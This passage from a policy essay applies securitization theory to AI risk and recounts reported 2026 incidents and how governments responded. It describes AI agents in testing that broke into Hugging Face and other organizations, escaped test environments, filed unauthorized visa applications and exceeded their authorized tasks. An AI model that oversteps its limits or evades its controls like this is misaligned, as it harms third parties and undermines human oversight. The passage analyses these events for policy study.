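A president who serves for four years has a 98% chance of leaving office without a major war if countries have nuclear weapons, compared with 89% if nobody has them. The next president faces the same choice and keeps the weapons for the same reason. But the average number of deaths per year is more than three times as high with nuclear weapons, and most of the expected victims belong to other countries or later generations. Rendall calls the tendency to neglect rare but enormous dangers the "tragedy of the uncommons."

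The public does not seem to make this calculation consciously. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war might well kill them, though most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986 Howard Schuman and his colleagues gave two reasons for this. People thought they could do nothing about nuclear war, and they saw it as a worry for the distant future, while inflation and unemployment were problems now. An opinion poll that finds widespread fear of AI would therefore be weak evidence of whether voters will reward a politician for acting on it.

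Other explanations rely less on miscalculation. Lewis-Jones thinks nuclear weapons have become part of how some states see themselves, so disarmament would threaten their identity as well as their defences. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), Uchaev and Kvartalnov compare nuclear weapons with climate change and blame a political system made up of separate states. Policymakers in that system tend to "eternalize" global threats, or treat them as permanent.

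Rendall thinks his argument probably holds for climate engineering, such as spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and possibly for AI. He is less sure about AI because many people expect the worst of the danger from superintelligence to pass once engineers know how to make it pursue the right goals, whereas nuclear weapons remain dangerous for as long as they exist. But Rendall doubts that AI will be so simple. Alignment may be a long and messy task, more like curing all diseases than curing polio, and a solution might not last. In that case, companies and governments could find the danger in any one year low enough to accept, and keep accepting it.

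### Futerman's warning about AI as a national project

In 2024, Futerman used Sears's theory to criticize Aschenbrenner's proposal for a government AI project. The essay was about the language that could start an AI race, while Futerman's later work with Katzke concentrated on the military consequences of such a race. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". "Existential" appeared seven times. Three of these uses referred to a race with China, and only one clearly meant the danger AI poses to humanity.

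Futerman thought Aschenbrenner's forecast could be self-fulfilling. If officials believe that their country's survival depends on having the best AI, they will race even if no rival is racing. After years of treating their lead as a matter of survival, they would also find it hard to give up some of it to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped they would. Futerman pointed out that the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's attempt to build a bomb had failed. Around 1960, many Americans also feared a "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles.

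He gave several reasons why the humanity claim might do better with AI than it did with the bomb:

- Nobody has superintelligence yet. In 1946 the United States already had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union would not renounce them first.
- A halt to advanced AI would directly affect far fewer people than giving up fossil fuels.
- AI companies have publicly acknowledged that their products might endanger humanity, so they would find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies did.
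- AI safety researchers have more money and better connections than the atomic scientists had after the war.

Futerman also suggested that superintelligence might cost so much that only a government convinced of an emergency would pay for it. Private investors have since committed money on that scale to Stargate without any such emergency, which weakens the suggestion. His point about the companies could also support the opposite conclusion. Their executives have warned of extinction and kept building the technology, which could persuade an audience that the danger is exaggerated.

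One reader of the essay felt that Futerman was appealing to Sears's authority and making the situation too abstract, and did not understand why the humanity claim was feasible for AI. Futerman replied that Sears had three detailed case studies and a number of shorter ones, which were too long to reproduce. The same reader pointed out that Futerman's argument was circular when he wrote that a victory for national security was dangerous by definition, because Sears's definition of failure already includes an inadequate response. Futerman admitted that he had worded this poorly. He also called the definition slippery, and said he could imagine macrosecuritization failing while governments still acted effectively.

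The same critic and Futerman disagreed about what to do if claims of a threat to all humanity cannot win. The critic was moving towards Aschenbrenner's side because political opposition to other measures seemed too strong, and thought Republicans might at least listen to national security officials. Futerman answered that pessimism about one strategy is no reason to adopt a more dangerous one. Governments could still test AI systems and protect model weights through ordinary politics.

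Another reader suggested that the main disagreement may be over how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner thought an extra six months of work at the right moment could be enough. If he is right, a national lead of a year or two would be extremely valuable. But if the problem takes decades, no plausible lead would be long enough, and the case for an agreement with China becomes much stronger. The answer depends on how hard the engineering is, so it can't be found in Sears's history of diplomacy.

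The historical evidence is also thin. Sears studied only three cases in detail, and the one about AI had no final outcome when he wrote. His sample may also be biased, because he looked at dangers that people had already presented as threats to humanity, which they are more likely to do when quieter methods have failed. A study that included dangers governments had dealt with early, without much alarm, might find more cooperation. Futerman's safest conclusion is that fear of a rival makes joint restraint harder. There is much weaker evidence that describing a danger differently can overcome this fear.

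### Would an AI incident come in time?

An AI incident might make the claim that AI threatens all humanity more persuasive if it showed people the danger before too many came to depend on the technology. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as there is no concrete evidence of it. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. A serious incident would give both sides of that debate evidence to examine.

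Hiroshima is a discouraging precedent. The bombing was highly visible, and it came when the United States had only a handful of bombs and no large industry was selling atomic power. Afterward, hardly anyone doubted that the bomb could destroy a city, but Oppenheimer saw its power as a reason for international control, while many in Congress saw an advantage worth keeping. An incident can convince people that a technology is powerful and still leave them disagreeing about whom it threatens. An AI incident would probably leave even more room for argument, since its cause might be as unclear as in the invented hospital case.

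Later nuclear scares came after the weapons had become entrenched. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and protests against testing spread around the world. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war. The next year they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and, with Britain, agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Fear had persuaded the three governments to give up the tests they could most easily do without, but they continued to test underground, and the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s.

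Governments can sometimes restrict a technology even after it is entrenched. Companies had been selling CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, for about fifty years when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production, and they afterwards tightened the limits. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and giving up CFCs would not weaken any army, so most governments could protect the ozone layer without first trusting a rival with their survival.

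Current AI models are already entrenched, but nobody depends on superintelligence yet, so an incident could still come early enough to help people who want limits on it. This opportunity may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, and inspecting large data centres would then no longer be enough to enforce limits. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if states reject every limit, since each country would benefit if its rival knew how to control the AI it built.

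A small incident could also do harm if engineers contained it quickly and officials concluded that their safeguards worked. Rendall and colleagues fear similar complacency if early attempts to align AI appear to succeed. They compare this with nuclear deterrence, where decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if there will never be one.

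## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach and others that AI companies disclosed afterwards gave governments a reason to treat AI itself as a threat. US President Trump declined to do so. By early December, his administration had put the country's intelligence chief in charge of a task force on AI, and AI companies had promised to hire auditors. But Trump refused to slow AI development, arguing that China might get ahead.

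### The breach and the later disclosures

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. Another case became public in October. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August.

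These incidents gave little basis for blaming a rival state, because American companies attributed the breaches to their own products. In the invented hospital case, by contrast, the national security adviser could point to a contact from China.

### Private talks at the White House

On August 4, White House officials met executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other firms to discuss how the government might review frontier models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that there was no plan to publish the details. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) refers to "secret safety measures" and reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

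The timing of these secret talks suggests an explanation other than the agent's escape. Trump's order of June 2 had given agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary arrangement for early access to new models, and that period ended on August 1. Officials might well have met the companies that week even if no agent had escaped. Governments also often bargain with companies in private, so the secrecy alone does not make these talks an exceptional measure.

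### Calls to slow down

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

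Coxon's warning was about survival, but Amodei's proposals were much closer to precaution, since most of them did not require governments to suspend any rules. The most likely exception is coordination between competitors, which might need some relief from antitrust law. The executives also had a commercial interest in the result, because a general slowdown could protect companies that were already ahead.

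Trump rejected the calls within days. Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On other occasions, he argued that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misused the technology, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

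Neither argument addressed what had happened in July, when agents caused the trouble by exceeding their instructions and no Chinese firm or criminal was involved. But Trump did not need to refute the warnings, because he was the audience whose agreement mattered most and he already believed that falling behind was the greater danger.

### What the companies' own pauses show

The companies themselves slowed some development. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got past its restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause most work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*,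 reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests.

These pauses provide little evidence about securitization, because no government ordered them and no public or legislature had to approve them. But they show that an incident can slow development without any political process when a developer loses confidence in its own controls. Fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity may also have contributed.

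The effect did not last long. By November 19 the blogger Zvi was discussing two new OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and a new version of Anthropic's Fable. Unlike the flu researchers of 2012, who had paused together, AI companies paused separately and for different lengths of time, so each had to worry about what its competitors were doing in the meantime.

### The White House Accord

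On September 29 Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a commitment to police themselves. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The signatories promised to create internal teams to monitor what their models can do and to work with independent auditors. A separate committee would oversee the teams.

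Trump called the accord "morally binding". It fills one page and originally had no penalties or timetable. Officials and companies later agreed on some dates. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), published by the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reported in early December that the companies had promised to set up their teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. The oversight committee was to meet by January 31, 2027.

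A company's promise is a weaker form of control than ordinary regulation, because breaking it carries no legal penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, could exert more pressure. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over agents that had escaped their test environments. The investigation was part of normal politics, because the FTC was acting under existing law.

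On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". In official U.S. documents, the new term covers all AI, including ordinary chatbots, so it does not mean superintelligence as Aschenbrenner and others use the word.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its first purpose was to ensure that the United States would "continue to lead the world" in AI. The day before, Clayton had told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". He said falling behind would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the country address them.

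In the earlier comparison between a disastrous accident and a rival's victory, a state had to accept more of one danger to reduce the other. Clayton presented speed as protection against both, which left him no reason to slow down after an accident. A leading company may discover a new danger first and have more time to prepare others for it. But it's hard to see how being first would have prevented the July breach, since the agents belonged to one of the leading AI companies.

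Trump had said he would model the group on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces. It is much smaller than that. Stan points out that it has no budget and no authority under any statute. The group held its first meeting on October 15 and, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, formally adopted a charter. It has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, which puts the deadline in February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees:

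| Committee | Leader | The leader's main job |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael | Technology chief at the Pentagon |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Director of the government's personnel office |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC |

Michael's committee may matter most. It will work out how companies should warn the government about breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems. If the Pentagon's technology chief designs that system, defence officials could learn about the next incident before civilian regulators or the public do, which would help them decide how to present it. Bigo and the Paris School would look for securitization in arrangements like this more than in Trump's speeches.

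The group is less military than its members' job titles suggest. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and he became intelligence chief only in July. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has cited the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. Under its reported charter, the group is to advise on civil liberties and the consequences of excessive regulation, as well as on cybersecurity. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members.

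In public Clayton often sounded like a regulator. On October 17 he said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". Asked about AI systems that hack websites, he told developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He treated the visa applications as a product failure, and did not describe the machine as an enemy or look for a foreign actor behind it. He told Anthropic to help the affected organizations repair their systems and said the task force was considering mandatory reports.

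The task force warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Without such backing, Clayton would have to rely on the powers of other agencies, or on companies' fear of them.

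### Who would receive the next incident report

On October 8, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a proposal from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. The bill would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the department who has access to their model weights, report unprompted actions by their models, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

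The two senators gave different reasons for the same bill. Banks spoke of adversaries trying to steal American technology, while Gillibrand feared that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Lawmakers can evidently agree on a measure without agreeing on the threat, provided that the measure addresses both concerns. This bill does, although it seems to give priority to theft. Contractors would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, but seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model after they judged it to be material.

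Democratic committee leaders in the House also asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. By November, several bodies wanted to be notified of future incidents.

| Recipient | What companies would report | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, under the Banks–Gillibrand bill | Theft of model weights and other national security incidents | 72 hours | Only if the bill becomes law |
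| The Pentagon, under the Banks–Gillibrand bill | Serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour | 7 days | Only if the bill becomes law |
| House committees | Safety and misalignment incidents | 48 hours | None, because it is a request |
| The Super Intelligence Force | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems | Not yet decided | Officials are considering a legal duty |

Reporting rules are typical of risk-based governance, and none of these rules would suspend a normal procedure. But it still matters who receives the reports, because members of Congress can hold public hearings about an incident, while the Pentagon can classify what it learns.

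### The Justice Department and the Pentagon

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force with a memorandum dated October 13 and released on November 5. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, and its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes its purpose as guarding against misuse by foreign states, transnational criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud and other unlawful conduct.

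Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche's promise that AI would not be "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". This describes people who misuse AI. It doesn't fit an agent that breaks into another company's systems on its own initiative well, although incidents of that kind had caused most of the summer's alarm. Prosecutors are used to looking for a culprit, so the focus on bad actors may reflect their habits as much as a deliberate choice. The task force will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

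The armed forces kept pushing for faster adoption of AI. On September 30, the day after the accord, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, described its mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office's existing programmes continued as before.

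Trump had ordered faster military adoption of AI in June, before the breach, so these steps show only that the incidents did not interrupt the acceleration, not that they caused it. The new name had even less effect than these steps.

### What voters were worried about

On November 3 the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*, which reports the result, gives no sample size, but a bigger problem is that the question combines AI with data centres. A voter angry about electricity prices would give the same answer as one afraid of losing control of AI. The result also doesn't show which way the issue moved voters, though the advertising suggests it moved them against data centres.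 Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres during the general election, almost all of them negative.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Voters approved more than 30 measures to restrict data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of these were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally opposes such restrictions, but it is right to warn against treating the measures as a national vote on AI.

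The poll and the ballot measures are therefore weak evidence that the public had accepted AI as a threat to survival, and better evidence that many Americans wanted to restrain the industry for everyday reasons. Those reasons could affect development more than anything the federal government did about the Hugging Face breach. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans on new data centres might affect about 45% of planned American capacity. If that happened, ordinary local politics would slow AI without anyone claiming that humanity was in danger.

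Federal law will probably change more slowly. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will control committees and be able to issue subpoenas. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings on AI safety incidents early in the year. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. In The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026), Charu Chanana of the investment bank Saxo predicts "two years of political confrontation" and legislative gridlock.

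Some politicians wanted to go much further. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, shared it and wrote that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", and that this could not wait until 2027. Ansari came closer than any company head to a full securitizing move, because she presented a danger to everyone, an urgent deadline and a drastic measure. But she proposed to act through Congress, whose term had only a few weeks left.

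### Talks with China

Trump dismissed guardrails in public while his officials discussed them with China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on September 24 that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit that week. On September 25 the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the countries would create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reproduces the American and Chinese statements, which are almost the same except that the Chinese one uses "AI" instead of "SI".

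The channel could change how officials interpret an incident. According to Reuters' sources, it is meant to keep incidents and misunderstandings from growing into national security crises. If an AI agent of unknown origin damaged American hospitals, for example, Chinese officials could use the channel to quickly share what they knew. American officials would then have less reason to accept the first accusation they heard, although they would still have to decide whether to believe the reply. By mid-November the channel was not yet working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the two governments were relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

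After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This covers much more than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which concerned human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but it is vague. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the meeting included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major.

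Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and added that "whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. This was a little softer than his position in September. At the Shenzhen summit he still rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

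Bessent also kept cooperation and competition apart. He said that human control of military operations had nothing to do with competition, but that in the AI race "we must stay ahead". He described Chinese models as dangerous and claimed that any AI-based attack came from them. He argued that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. His claim about attacks is wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their own agents breached other organizations. But it shows how an official can use fear of AI to justify developing more of it, by attributing the danger to a rival's models.

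Competition also continued in practice. Four days before the summit, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partner countries had signed a declaration on protecting AI's supply chains. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

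The talks may reduce the risk of accidental war, but they are not an agreement to restrain AI development. Each government accepted a limit that it probably wanted anyway, since few leaders want to lose control of their own armed forces. The talks resemble the partial test ban of 1963 in this respect.

### Responses elsewhere

Other governments mostly used ordinary procedures. The European Union sent requests for information, which its AI Act provides for, and Australia's parliament held an inquiry. In September, an official British update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator. Officials outside the United States had less power over OpenAI and Anthropic than American officials did, because both companies are based there. The European response fits Guo and Zhang's finding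 that European officials treat AI largely as a product to certify.

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on September 23, and the Associated Press reported their warning that AI could endanger everyone. This was the most prominent international audience to which company heads had made such a claim. A briefing does not commit the Council to any action, whereas in 2014 the Council had formally determined that the Ebola outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. The United States and China, the two powers best placed to restrain AI, are also permanent members with vetoes.

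### Applying the five questions to the American response

Two claims about danger competed in the United States, so each needs its own answers.

| Question | Claim that a rival is the threat | Claim that AI is the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Who claimed a threat to survival? | Nobody quite did, but Trump, Clayton and Bessent warned about falling behind | Coxon most plainly, followed by Wang and Ansari |
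| To what? | American security and technological leadership | Humanity |
| Who accepted it? | Senior officials, many of whom already believed it in June | Some members of Congress, but not the president |
| Which normal rules did officials set aside? | None clearly, though they kept some talks private | None |
| Who gained control? | The intelligence chief and the Pentagon's technology chief, without new legal powers | No public body, since companies decided when to pause |

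The last row contains the main evidence for national securitization. Trump gave the intelligence chief the leading role in AI policy, and a Pentagon official is designing the system for reporting incidents. Clayton also cited the danger from adversaries as one reason for the work. But officials did not suspend any normal rule in response to the incidents or tell the public that the nation's survival was at risk. The June export controls on Anthropic's models came closer to an exceptional measure than anything the administration did after the Hugging Face breach.

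There is better evidence that the claim of a threat to humanity failed, at least with Trump. People with technical authority made versions of it to the public, Congress and the Security Council, and Trump answered that AI was "almost completely good". The claim did not clearly fail everywhere, because most of the people who raised the alarm asked for modest measures, and some of those, such as outside auditors, appeared in the accord. The next Congress may also be more receptive.

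Much of what officials did was ordinary regulation. The FTC investigated, senators drafted a bill, and Clayton spoke about responsible manufacturers. The accord was regulation only in a loose sense, because it relied on promises. Still, in the terms of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, most of the response was politicized rather than securitized.

A mixture therefore fits best. The rival-as-threat framing served mainly as a reason to reject stronger rules, as it had before July, and did not give officials a mandate for emergency action. They responded instead with voluntary commitments and plans for incident reporting, and gave security agencies a larger part in both. The larger part for security agencies is a modest change, but it could outlast the others. Once companies are used to reporting incidents to Pentagon officials, a later government might find the arrangement convenient and keep it.

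### Why this is a weak test

The incidents killed nobody and left nobody without hospital treatment, and most people learned about them from the news. Officials who would accept voluntary audits after a breach of computer systems might demand emergency powers after hundreds of deaths. The absence of exceptional measures in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster.

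The administration had also committed itself to faster AI development before July. Trump was repeating existing policy when he cited China as a reason not to slow down, so it is impossible to tell how much the incidents influenced him. A president who already worried about AI could have used the same events to argue for licences or a halt. Trump's response shows that incidents of this size did not change the mind of one determined government, but a less decided government might react differently.

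The period is also short, with fewer than five months between the Hugging Face breach and the last of these decisions. Clayton's recommendations are due in February 2027, after the new Congress has met, and the independent committee that will judge whether companies keep to the accord may not first meet until the end of January. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the main new law took about nine months, and the growth in laboratories took years to become visible.

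## Whether presenting AI as an existential threat after a crisis is wise

Someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still think it unwise for a president to say so after a disaster. The warning could lead governments to restrain a dangerous technology in time, but it could also give them emergency powers that they misuse and are slow to surrender. The dispute is therefore about how governments behave in emergencies as well as how dangerous AI is.

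### What emergency politics costs

Wæver generally prefers desecuritization, and his preference rests on two premises. The first is that treating an issue as a matter of survival changes how a country decides about it. Rita Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, quotes his list of the effects, which he considered inevitable: a logic of necessity, fewer choices and more power for a smaller elite. The second is that these effects usually do more harm than slow decisions that opponents are free to challenge. If a president said after an AI disaster that the nation might not survive another, a senator who asked for evidence could look reckless.

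Floyd, who studies the ethics of security, accepts that securitization is often harmful but denies that it always is, citing a widespread and highly lethal infectious disease as an exception. She thinks the deaths from COVID-19 and the success of lockdowns cast doubt on the view that desecuritization is morally better. One case cannot refute a general preference for desecuritization, but leaders cannot use that preference to recognize exceptions.

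Paul Roe, who took part in the same symposium, pointed out that a legislature can debate at length and still approve violent or otherwise harmful policies. Ordinary politics lets people object, but it does not guarantee a milder result.

### How governments use emergency powers

Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that politicians in a crisis seek more control over citizens whether or not it helps. *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (Kemp, 2021) cites a comparison of 20 kinds of response to COVID-19, in which surveillance and the use of police and soldiers were among the seven least effective. Kemp blames "elite panic", in which leaders fear that the public will descend into chaos, although disaster researchers have found that mass panic is rare.

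In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) compared countries' constitutions. After adjusting for the severity of natural disasters, they found that more people died where the constitution's emergency rules benefited the executive more. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. The comparison can't prove this, because badly governed countries may also be more likely to adopt such constitutions.

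Kemp thinks intelligence agencies and large technology companies benefit most from emergency surveillance. Both would probably be involved in an AI emergency, since the agencies would want access to the most capable models and the companies own them.

But Kemp does not oppose fast or drastic action. He supports lockdowns and argues that governments can impose them openly and democratically. He praises Taiwan, where officials and volunteer programmers worked together on apps that showed where to find masks. His evidence is stronger against secrecy, soldiers and surveillance than against describing a danger as urgent. Most of the powers he criticizes also restrict the whole population, whereas a halt to AI training would restrict a few companies.

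### Protecting humanity or extending power

Nathan Sears made a case for claims on behalf of humanity before he developed his theory of why they fail. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy centered on humanity's survival. Sears argued that people have created dangers that could end civilization or the human species, and that these are security threats because security means protection from threats to survival. He considered existing approaches inadequate and argued that national security thinking could make the dangers worse. His alternative relied on restraint between states and on resilience, according to a summary of the article.

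In *Existential security* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, the scholar who distinguished threats from risks, object to several steps in this argument. They argue that talk of a single humanity hides large differences in who creates a danger and who suffers from it. Someone also has to decide what humanity needs, and powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's. Finally, they doubt that anyone can simply transfer the language of security from the nation to the planet, because that language developed around sovereign states and their enemies.

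Hobson and Corry are also concerned about governments treating a distant risk as an emergency. Unlike a government responding to a particular threat, one that tries to remove every condition that might one day make a catastrophe possible has no obvious place to stop. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance of the entire planet.

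Sears's defenders could answer that powerful states already act on AI in their own interests, and will keep doing so if nobody speaks for humanity. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports both sides. It allows five states to keep nuclear weapons while requiring its other members to go without them, which is the kind of hierarchy Hobson and Corry fear. But it has probably also helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. An AI halt could similarly protect people everywhere while preserving the lead of the companies that already have the best models. Hobson and Corry therefore have a strong argument for giving weaker states a say in the terms, but a weaker one against having an agreement at all.

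### When ordinary politics is too slow

The main practical argument for emergency action has three premises. AI could cause an irreversible disaster, perhaps because a dangerous model has copied itself or someone has published its weights. The danger could grow faster than a legislature can pass a law. Emergency measures could reduce the danger in time.

The second premise depends heavily on how likely the disaster is. After the anthrax letters, Congress took about nine months to pass its main new law. If an irreversible disaster had a 1% chance of happening each month, the chance over nine months would be about 9%, and few people would want to wait. If the monthly chance were 0.01%, the total would be about 0.1%, and the case for letting the legislature finish would be much stronger.

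Governments can also act quickly under ordinary law if they have prepared in advance. On March 13, 2019, three days after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in the United States. It used powers that Congress had already given it, and nobody had to claim that the nation's survival was at stake. A similar law for AI could let a regulator suspend a model for 30 days on specified evidence and require the regulator to justify any extension to a court.

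Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend that governments manage AI risks continuously through conventional policy and plan for the long term instead of making emergency decisions. They expect this to make international agreements easier, because officials can acknowledge a serious risk without naming an enemy. They admit that risk-based governance can create a vague, permanent sense of insecurity and encourage people to monitor themselves. It also requires governments to trust one another and to update their rules as the technology changes.

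They think some controls would probably require securitization first, such as a government system to register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability level. That may be too pessimistic for controls within one country, since governments already use ordinary law to require approval for every new medicine. The claim is more plausible for an international system, because states would have to let foreign inspectors into facilities they consider vital to their defence.

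Risk-based governance is the better default because it can handle most foreseeable AI accidents and leaves decisions open to challenge. It is not enough when a disaster is close, existing laws don't cover it and delay would make it irreversible. Governments will face that situation less often if they write powers to act quickly into ordinary law before a crisis.

### Floyd's criteria for just securitization

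Floyd based her theory of securitization on the just war tradition, a centuries-old body of thought about when war is right and how to fight it. The theory concerns measures so harmful that most reasonable people would normally reject them. Five of its eleven criteria cover the decision to start securitization, three cover the conduct of the measures, and three cover ending them. If the first five are met, securitization is permissible but not obligatory.

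Suppose an AI agent has escaped its developer's control and killed several hundred people. One proposed response is an internationally verified halt, in which the United States, China and other countries stop training more capable models and inspectors check large data centres. The other is state custody, in which the American government moves the most capable American models to a classified facility, where engineers with security clearance keep working on them.

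The first five criteria apply before either measure begins.

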